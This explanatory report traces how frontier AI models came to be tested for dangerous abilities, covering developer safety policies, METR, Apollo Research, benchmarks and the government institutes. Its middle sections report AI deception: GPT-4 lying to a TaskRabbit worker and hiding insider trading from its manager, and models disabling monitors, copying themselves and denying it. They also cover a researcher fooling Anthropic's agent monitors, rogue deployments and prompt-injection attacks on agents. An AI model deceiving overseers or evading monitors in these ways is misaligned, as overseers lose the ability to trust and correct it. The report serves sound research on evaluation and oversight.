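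Anthropic's first work on deliberate misuse concerned biological weapons. It had to decide with biosecurity experts which abilities would make a model dangerous, and then build tests for them. The tests had to measure what the model could do, not whether it refused to help, because someone who stole the model could cheaply retrain it to stop refusing.

Anthropic promised to run its tests every three months and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would have taken to produce the same model without improvements in training methods.

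The tests also needed a safety margin, so that they would give a warning before a model became dangerous. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of D. The tests should then give a warning from D/6 onwards. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just before it reaches D/6, finds nothing, and tests again after a fourfold increase:

latest first warning = 4 × D/6 ≈ 0.67D

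The warning still comes in time for evaluators to finish their work, because effective compute can grow by another half before the model becomes dangerous. If Anthropic tested only after each eightfold increase, a model could reach 1.3D between tests, unless a quarterly test caught it first.

This schedule creates a lot of work. A model with 64 times the effective compute of the last one tested would need three rounds of tests along the way, one for each fourfold increase. The three-month rule can require up to four rounds a year, and each round must cover both misuse and autonomy.

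A warning from a test would create more work for Anthropic. If the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and investigate whether the model was close to being dangerous. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would have to build a better one before resuming. Before Anthropic could release a level 3 model, leading experts also had to spend at least dozens of hours on each topic trying to get dangerous help from the model with its protections on. Anthropic had to define the tests for level 4 before it trained any level 3 model.

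Anthropic's safety policy created demand for a kind of evidence that evaluation science could not yet supply. The company activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests don't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

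### From one policy to twelve

When Anthropic announced its own safety policy, it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework. ARC Evals, now METR, published its proposal a week later as *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under the proposal, a developer would state which capabilities it could not yet handle safely, what protections it had, how it would test for warning signs, how it would respond to them, and how outsiders could check that it kept these commitments. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, but thought that companies could adopt them quickly and that regulators could learn from the results.

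It hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. At the end of October 2023, still only Anthropic had a policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were preparing theirs, and METR recorded that both published them before the Seoul summit in May 2024. By March 2025, METR counted twelve developers with policies, as Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI had added theirs.

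### Did governments cause the policies?

Before the first developer safety policy appeared, governments were already pressing companies to test their models. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from leading developers, including promises to test for self-replication. In its policy, Anthropic acknowledges the work of ARC Evals and "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, EU and US. METR noted that Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, had already discussed responsible scaling in a speech.

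Donelan asked companies in September 2023 to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. According to MIRI (2023), an AI safety research organisation, the request went to Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all but Inflection had published replies by 27 October. Anthropic published its policy in the same month as the request. The policy already had board approval and detailed test procedures, so Anthropic had probably been working on it for some time. Anthropic's reply to the government, reproduced in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, is dated 5 October, after the policy took effect.

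The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described responsible scaling as something several companies were "already putting into action", and did not claim that the government had invented the idea. It said the accompanying guide brought together existing thinking from companies, universities and civil society.

The replies mostly described what the companies were already doing. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 15 researchers scored the six companies against the guide's 42 recommended practices. Anthropic scored highest, at 82%, and Meta lowest, at 48%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost points because they had not yet published a policy on responsible scaling. Both published one within the next seven months, so the request may have hurried them, but they were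 already working on their policies when they replied.

The case for the Seoul summit is stronger. Its sixteen signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, shows that they also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, assess whether their models had crossed them, and not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

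Three of the sixteen original signatories already had policies. Of the other thirteen, seven had published one by March 2025, as had Magic and NVIDIA, which signed up later. The number of policies published around the deadline suggests that it mattered. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that had published no policy, including the original signatories Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

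The institutes did not necessarily cause any of this, because a summit influences companies by giving them a public deadline and putting them in front of ministers and each other. The Bletchley request predated AISI, and in June 2023 the responsible British department had only one AI researcher.

AISI existed by the time of the Seoul agreement. Its leaders claim some credit for the agreement, and their expertise may have improved the text. But the text mentions government testing only as one source of evidence that companies should consider "as appropriate", so the agreement did not depend on a state laboratory. AISI's conference to help companies write their policies is a clearer contribution, although nobody has measured its effect.

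The three early policies would very probably exist without the institutes. Some of the nine later ones might not exist without the Seoul summit, but that summit could have taken place even if AISI had not existed.

### How much do the policies require?

The number of policies matters less than what they commit companies to do. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored all twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions. A policy scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. It loses points for vague promises such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it.

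The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A policy combining the best provision from any company on each criterion would score 51%. These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop the practices it draws on. The scores also measure only what companies wrote, so they would be too low for a company with good unpublished procedures and too high for one that broke its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a report on its evaluations, despite a commitment to share the results.

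Companies that had policies before Seoul generally promise more than those that wrote theirs afterwards. The table combines these scores with METR's December 2025 comparison, which recorded whether each policy included certain elements.

| | Three companies with policies before Seoul | Nine companies with policies after Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from Stelling and colleagues | 29% | 16% |
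| Range of scores | 20% to 34% | 8% to 24% |
| Sets capability thresholds | 3 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| Says when or how often to test | 3 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| Addresses bringing out a model's full abilities in tests | 3 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Sets conditions for halting development | 3 of 3 | 5 of 9 |

The groups' scores overlap. Google DeepMind, with 20%, scored below both Meta and G42, although SaferAI had helped to write G42's policy. The gap suggests that the Seoul summit did more to add companies to the list than to add evaluation work. It does not show that a summit produces weaker policies than a company would write unprompted, because the early companies have had longer to revise their policies and they build some of the most capable models.

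Even the better figures make the policies look stronger than they are. METR found that nine of the twelve mention the timing or frequency of tests, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve a score of 10% or less for committing to a regular schedule. Only Anthropic, which set intervals by both time and computing power, got full marks. METR also counts xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, but the sentence it quotes is about thresholds that the company "may utilize". Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI's draft included specific thresholds, which the company removed from the final version.

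### What happened when the promises became inconvenient?

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of trying to follow such a policy. After the first year, it admitted several lapses, which it lists in its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one set of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety margin, and it said that existing methods could not predict such a margin with confidence.

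Anthropic responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That is plausible, since three days is a small delay and a careless test can miss a dangerous ability. But the change also halved the number of regularly scheduled tests required. A company that sets its own rules can make such a change even if an outside body objects.

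Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Until then, its policy had been a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

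Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. The person who led the policy's rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* stresses that the company lowered none of its existing protections.

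The new version weakened what Anthropic had to do about a bad result, but it did not obviously reduce the demand for evaluations. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining how its models' capabilities, possible threats and its safeguards fit together. In some circumstances, it must have outside experts review the report. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers.

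Anthropic had already done work of this kind because of difficulties with its thresholds. Earlier in February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work, although the old policy required such an analysis only once a model crossed the threshold.

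The other companies' policies are similarly flexible. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's 2025 version both let each company judge its safeguards partly against those of its competitors. If a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, the company could argue that its own model added little risk. Under such a clause, a company's response to a test result depends on the least careful developer, but the company still has to test its model to know whether the clause applies.

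### Reasons to test without a policy

Developers would have had reasons to test their models even without safety policies. Anthropic compared its policy to the safety testing that carmakers and aircraft manufacturers do before selling a product, and said that such testing ultimately benefits customers. Businesses that build on another company's model also have reason to ask about the model's risks, because they may inherit some of the legal liability. Developers also want to know what their models can do. Shevlane and colleagues noted that results on dangerous capabilities often track a model's general ability, so a test of whether a model can hack a network also indicates something about how useful it is for programming.

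Reputation can also give companies a reason to test their models. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The tests of GPT-4 are the best evidence that such motives can be enough to prompt testing, because OpenAI and its testers ran them before the White House commitments, the first safety policy or either institute existed.

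These motives are weaker when a test is slow, expensive and likely to delay a product. A laboratory trial of whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology takes months, and a bad result could cost the developer far more than the trial. Competition also discourages sharing results early because, as Shevlane and colleagues warned, they could alert rivals to a coming model. Liability gives a company a reason to find dangers before its customers do, but it also discourages detailed promises, which can become evidence against the company. This may help explain why so many of the policies use "may" instead of "will".

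The policies created much less demand for independent testing than for testing by developers themselves. None of the twelve companies scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet or help design its evaluations, and all scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators reported. A developer's staff know the model better and have fuller access to it, so they are the obvious people to answer many questions about it. The developer needs outsiders when they have knowledge its staff lack, or when it wants other people to believe the answer.

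## What did METR, Apollo Research and universities achieve without the state?

Researchers outside the AI companies were testing leading models for dangerous autonomy before any government had a body to do it. In 2022 a small team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was working on ways to tell whether a model could act dangerously without human help. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, led the team, then called ARC Evals and now METR. OpenAI gave the team several early versions of GPT-4 to test, and Anthropic gave it access to Claude. METR's *Research* page dates the team's public account of both sets of tests to 17 March 2023, a month before the UK government announced its taskforce.

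The team wanted to know whether a model could survive on a rented server, earn money and use it to make more copies of itself. Letting a model try would have been reckless, so the team imagined the easiest route to an AI takeover, picked out its hardest steps and turned those into tasks, as Barnes explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview from June 2023. If a model fails at a step that every route requires, it cannot complete any of them. That conclusion holds only if the step is unavoidable and the model really cannot do it, so the team spent most of its effort getting the best performance out of the model.

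ARC Evals ran each test in a loop, which it described on its early website. A prompt gave the model a task and a list of tools, and the model proposed an action. If the action was safe and legal, the team carried it out and returned the result. Otherwise, the team simulated the result. For example, when a model emailed the target of a scam, a researcher received the message and replied as the target.

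GPT-4 could not browse the internet at the time, so a person acted as its browser and made the clicks it specified. Sometimes the researchers had the model generate several possible actions and chose the best, or corrected a factual mistake to see whether it could then finish the task. They did this partly because they could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on examples of the task.

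GPT-4 managed some individual steps. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. The model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved, and when the worker asked if it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. It was worse at combining steps. Barnes recalled that it could list everything a phishing campaign involves but would send the email before building the fake website the email linked to.

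ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. OpenAI added that nobody could judge the released model reliably until ARC had tested the final version and done its own fine-tuning. ARC Evals wrote that it had not yet completed an evaluation of any model that it would consider authoritative.

The team then built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey of the field, describes the tasks as ranging from simple text retrieval to fine-tuning a language model. The agents completed only the easiest ones. The team would have considered an agent capable of replicating only if it had completed almost all of them.

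ARC's early tests were weak evidence about how dangerous GPT-4 was, but they established a way of testing models. ARC gave GPT-4 a task, tools and a controlled environment, as AISI later did with the models it tested on its cyber ranges.

### What the UK taskforce started with

In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce, the British body that became AISI, said it was "building on and supporting the work" of existing organisations. It announced that before the Bletchley summit it would work with ARC Evals to assess risks just beyond those of the most advanced models. It also planned to work with Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and the think tank RAND. The security firm Trail of Bits would help with cyber risks, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project would join on secondment to develop tests of AI's effects on society. Paul Christiano, who ran ARC and advised ARC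 Evals, sat on the taskforce's advisory board.

The taskforce argued that unless a neutral third party developed evaluations, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". ARC Evals was already evaluating models from two of those companies as a third party. The taskforce could offer public money and official standing, but it did not come up with the idea of independent testing or develop the first methods for it.

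ARC's work probably influenced the American government too. METR takes credit for making self-replication tests standard, and cites the companies' promise to the White House to run them. METR makes this claim on a recruitment page and may overstate its influence, but ARC's tests had been public for four months when the companies made that promise. METR also says there that its work inspired several developers to set up their own evaluation teams, but it doesn't name them, which makes that claim harder to check.

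### Measuring how long AI can work

METR next compared models with people. Its *Sitemap* for 2024 lists tests of GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models, and a study of AI agents against human experts in research engineering. The study used seven tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster, and 61 experts attempted them for eight hours at a time. Given two hours in total, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. Given eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and given 32, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents worked quickly but benefited less from extra time, so the time limit largely determined which group scored higher.

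METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) turned this idea into a single measure, the time horizon. The researchers assembled 170 tasks and recorded how long people took to complete them. AI agents then attempted the same tasks. For each agent, METR fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If an agent has a one-hour horizon and b is 1, its chance of success is 50% on a one-hour task, 33% on a two-hour task and 80% on a 15-minute task. An agent with a one-hour horizon therefore can't reliably do tasks that take a human an hour, and it may take more or less than an hour to attempt them.

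METR found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The measure became popular partly because it puts models of very different ability on one scale, whereas most benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right. But it requires tasks long enough to challenge the newest model, and METR has to find people who can do those tasks and measure how long they take. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter described even the expanded set as nearly saturated.

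Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Their update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Evaluators therefore cannot yet solve their shortage of good tests by having models write them.

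METR had a different problem when it studied whether AI speeds up programmers. Its first randomised trial, with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks, found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed them down. A larger follow-up suggested a speed-up, but METR no longer trusts the method. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they might have had to do the work without AI. The follow-up therefore lost many of the tasks where AI helped most and probably underestimated the speed-up.

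The state had little visible part in this research. Most of METR's staff worked on the time-horizon project. They ran the original experiments on METR's own software and only later moved to AISI's Inspect. METR also helped the state. Its *Progress Report* (2025) says that AISI used MALT, METR's dataset of model behaviours that can spoil an evaluation, to test how reliably different monitors detect those behaviours. At least one government unit also uses Hawk, METR's platform for running large numbers of evaluations.

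### From testing models to inspecting companies

METR has argued since January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release, for example when a company uses it internally. In early 2026 it therefore assessed whole companies. It also continued to test individual models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission). But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running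 against a determined effort to shut it down.

As part of the project, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. Playing a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors could not see the researcher's notes, which made the test easier than a real model's task would be. METR thinks that monitors with access to the notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. In October, METR's *Updates* reported that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

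How much METR could see and publish varied from one review to the next. For Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

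METR saw much more for a second study two weeks later, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish an unwelcome conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust because they cannot check the evidence.

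Some critics don't share that trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. The dispute had reached Washington by September 2026, when Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk.

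METR has no authority over developers, but neither does AISI, since developers can withdraw access from either. The personal ties are a better reason to want a second evaluator, but they did not stop METR from contradicting Anthropic in public. METR also gained access to four leading companies' internal models through voluntary agreements, so an evaluator evidently does not have to be part of a government to get such access.

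### Apollo Research and scheming

Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research in 2023 and is its chief executive. Apollo studies scheming, which he defines in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) as models knowingly deceiving people to pursue their own goals while hiding their abilities and intentions.

Apollo's first well-known experiment put GPT-4 in charge of trading at a simulated investment firm. Its manager made clear that trading on inside information was unacceptable, and the model then received a tip about a coming merger. Under pressure to make money, it usually traded on the tip anyway and gave its manager a false explanation. Apollo presented the result at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, when it was already a partner of the UK taskforce. The experiment required only ordinary access to GPT-4, but the summit gave Apollo, then a new organisation, an audience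 of ministers and company leaders.

A year later Apollo tested several leading models in six situations designed to tempt them to scheme. A model might receive a goal, then come across documents showing that its developers planned to replace it with one that had a different goal. Five of the models schemed in at least one situation, for instance by trying to switch off a monitoring system or copy themselves to another server. OpenAI's o1 was the most persistent, and denied what it had done in most follow-up interviews. Many of the prompts told the model to pursue its goal at all costs, so the study is better evidence that models can scheme than that they would in ordinary use.

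This work depended on developers more than on governments. OpenAI gave Apollo early access to o1, and in 2025 the two organisations tested a training method meant to reduce scheming. The rate of covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, although the researchers warned that part of the drop might have come from the model learning to recognise tests. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Apollo advised against releasing it because it deceived so readily. Anthropic published that advice in the model's system card and released a later version.

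Apollo's early funding was philanthropic. The research charity Rethink Priorities housed it at first, and the private funder Open Philanthropy was an early donor. Apollo now also offers monitoring software called Watcher. AISI has collaborated with Apollo on topics including how a developer might argue that a model is not scheming. Apollo has not published how much of its income came from governments, but it was studying deception well before AISI published on sandbagging.

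### Benchmarks from universities

University researchers rarely get access to unreleased models, but they can build tests that others use. Carnegie Mellon University released WebArena in July 2023 to test agents on working copies of websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum. *Evaluating Large Language Models* reports that the best agent based on GPT-4 completed 10.59% of WebArena's tasks.

In August 2024, Stanford researchers released Cybench, a benchmark of 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. In each task, a player must break into a program or decode a message to find a hidden string of text. The researchers knew the fastest human team's time on each task, which ranged from two minutes to almost 25 hours. They tested eight publicly available models. Without hints, the models solved only tasks that had taken the fastest team 11 minutes or less. The US institute used Cybench in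 its tests of OpenAI's o1 later that year.

AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent. For example, an agent asked to summarise a user's emails might read one with hidden instructions to send the attacker money. The benchmark combines 97 ordinary tasks with attacks like this to make 629 test cases. In January 2025 the US institute published an extension of it. When the institute tested an agent built with Claude, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

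A state body clearly improved AgentDojo, an existing evaluation, by finding stronger attacks. Anyone relying on the old attacks would have thought the agent much safer than it was. Others might have found the stronger attacks eventually, since the benchmark was public and companies had an obvious reason to look for them. The institutes were only users of Cybench, which would have existed without them.

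### Who paid?

METR's first large sum came from philanthropists. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to develop and run tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR. The Audacious Project is a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott. RAND's *Canary* page confirms the joint grant and says RAND also contributed some of its own discretionary research money.

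By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is seven times the US institute's annual funding and close to AISI's annual budget, although METR's donors may pay it over several years.

METR receives some government money. It lists AISI among its donors and has a paid contract to advise the European AI Office, which it describes as a small part of its income. It does not say how much AISI gave, so outsiders cannot calculate the government's share. METR takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a lot of free model use. Barnes earlier wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that METR was open to donations from some individual employees of AI developers. METR now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier developer.

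Even if we knew AISI's exact share of METR's funding, we could not tell how much METR needed it. METR pools AISI's gift with money from foundations and individuals, so without it METR would have cut whatever it valued least or asked another donor. Given how much METR raised in 2026, it could probably have replaced a modest grant that year. A grant of the same size would have mattered much more in 2023, when METR was small and had not yet received the Audacious money.

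### What held them back

METR has named two different bottlenecks. In an online discussion about testing for Anthropic, it said it could not promise every large developer a thorough evaluation at short notice, but it considered developers' willingness to share access and information a bigger problem than its own capacity. Barnes, however, called hiring the "central constraint" on METR's research. METR needs people who understand how the newest models work, and AI companies offer them far higher pay. Its website lists 25 technical staff below its leadership, compared with 100 or more at AISI.

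The two statements are compatible. More staff would let METR do more research on time horizons, which it can measure with models that anyone can use, but they could not study what happens inside a company until the company let them in. METR suggested in the same discussion that developers could have one of its employees observe their work, which would take little of METR's time. The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 support this, since one or two people needed only three weeks to find weaknesses that the companies had missed.

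More money would not have bought that access, although it would help with other problems. In July 2026, evaluators told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that some developers now gave them days instead of weeks to test a model. Several testers often had to share one connection with a usage cap, so they could not run large tests in that time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the short deadlines and limited connections on the voluntary system, saying of the companies, "You have to stay on their good side".

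Cost is also becoming a constraint. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder cyber benchmark in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Buying information about one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model. For comparison, METR sought about $5 million to run each of its main research programmes for all of 2026.

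Small organisations also find it harder to protect what companies show them. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached, but a developer could reasonably hesitate to share its most valuable secrets with such a small nonprofit.

### Which achievements needed the state?

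| Work | Visible role of the state | Likely without the institutes? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' tests of GPT-4 and Claude | None, as they came before the taskforce | Certain |
| METR's time horizon | AISI is one of METR's donors | Very likely |
| Apollo's tests of scheming in 2024 | Collaboration with AISI, but OpenAI gave access to o1 directly | Very likely |
| Cybench | The US institute used it after its release | Very likely |
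| Apollo's trading experiment | Partnership with the taskforce, and an audience at Bletchley | The experiment, yes; its early influence is unclear |
| Stronger attacks for AgentDojo | The US institute published them | Probably, but later |
| METR's inspections of four companies | AISI's donation, of unknown size | Unclear |

The last row is the hardest to judge, and only partly because of money. Companies may have given METR access partly because governments were watching. A developer that lets a nonprofit test its models can argue that it does not need a regulator, and by 2026 officials in several countries had been asking about these risks for three years. But OpenAI and Anthropic gave ARC Evals access in 2022 and early 2023, when there was no institute and very little pressure from governments, so they would probably have continued without either. It is less certain that Google and Meta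 would have given METR access to their internal models, because they did so only after the institutes had made outside testing normal, and neither company has explained what persuaded it.

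## What did early access to unreleased models let governments add?

Governments were not the first to get early access to unreleased models, but the institutes could still have contributed if they got better access than private evaluators or used it to run tests that nobody else could.

### What access consists of

The value of testing a model before its release varies widely with the terms of access, including how much time the evaluator gets. AISI estimated in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that a round of automated tests takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checks and a written report. Tests with more manual work, such as devising new attacks, take one to two weeks, and studies with human participants can take several weeks. An evaluator with a week of access can therefore do little beyond automated testing, and AISI warned against drawing strong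 conclusions from automated tests alone.

Different tests also require different versions of the model. An evaluator measuring what a model can do wants a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Testing whether the safeguards work requires the exact configuration that the public will get, which may not be ready when testing starts.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers often hide some or all of this text from customers, but it is useful evidence about why a model did something.

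Developers may also restrict what an evaluator can publish. An evaluator who can't publish can still warn the developer, but other researchers learn nothing from the test.

### A slow start

By 5 February 2024, UK AISI had begun testing models before their release. Most developers were slow to cooperate, and that April Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let AISI test a model before release. The same month, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them.

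Anthropic let AISI test a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and AISI shared its results with the US institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the release, argued that AISI had probably received only the shallowest kind of access, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Anthropic had also described its techniques for stopping the model from refusing as internal. The post contrasted Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The argument is weak evidence about the terms of AISI's access because it relies on what Anthropic left out, but the worry about shallow access is reasonable, since users have far more time than a tester to find dangerous abilities.

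### The joint tests of late 2024

In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested two unreleased models together and published long reports on both. The models were an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with several that were already public. The institutes gave the developers their findings before release.

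The table's figures come from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
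| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the hacking tests, a model got credit for a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting credit is

1 − (1 − p)^10

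A model with a 10% chance per attempt therefore gets credit about 65% of the time. This scoring suits threats where an attacker can easily see whether an attempt worked and try again. On single attempts, o1 solved 34.5% of the American challenges instead of 45%.

The institutes also needed to relate the scores to human ability. Expert reviewers rated the British hacking tasks on a scale that ran up to the skills of a well-resourced nation state. An "apprentice" on this scale has one to three years of professional experience. For biology, the US institute used multiple-choice questions about laboratory research that PhD-level experts had also answered. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found in their report on the upgraded Claude that it slightly beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had suitable software. It did much worse than the experts on laboratory protocols,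 cloning and scientific figures.

The small differences in the table mean little. In their full report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted only 13 apprentice-level tasks, so each task made up almost eight percentage points of the score. The upgraded Claude was also a comparison model for o1, and between the two exercises its apprentice score rose from 36% to 46%, while its machine-learning score apparently fell from 57% to 49% or less. These shifts may be due to changes in the tasks or the agent software, but they are as large as most of the gaps between models.

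The tests also had many limits. Both reports describe the time allowed only as "a limited period". The institutes received a version of o1 that lacked some of its final safeguards, and they had to work around its faults in using tools. Only two of the British hacking tasks required expert skill, and none required the skill of a nation state. AISI did not test either model's ability to trick people into giving up access, or its knowledge of how to attack critical infrastructure. The institutes told readers not to treat the results as a verdict on whether the models were safe to release.

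Early access added little to the American hacking results, because the US institute used a public benchmark that anyone could have run once the models came out. The institutes published their findings four weeks after Claude's release and two weeks after o1's, so other researchers did not get them early. The developers did get them early, when they could still act on them, but the institutes mention no resulting change to either model in their summaries. The British tests were harder to replace, since 32 of AISI's 47 hacking tasks were private. Private tasks are less likely to appear in a model's training data, so a model is less likely to do well on them by remembering the answers.

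### Two years of the same tests

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 combined two years of results from more than 30 systems. In late 2023, models succeeded at less than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. Two years later the best models averaged 50%, and AISI had tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, one that typically requires more than ten years of experience. On 11 tasks related to self-replication, success rose from below 5% to above 60%. AISI had not seen a model try to copy itself without instructions.

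Biology results also improved. The best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about fixing failed experiments. In another study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some plans written by models were workable, which is better evidence than a grader's opinion of the text.

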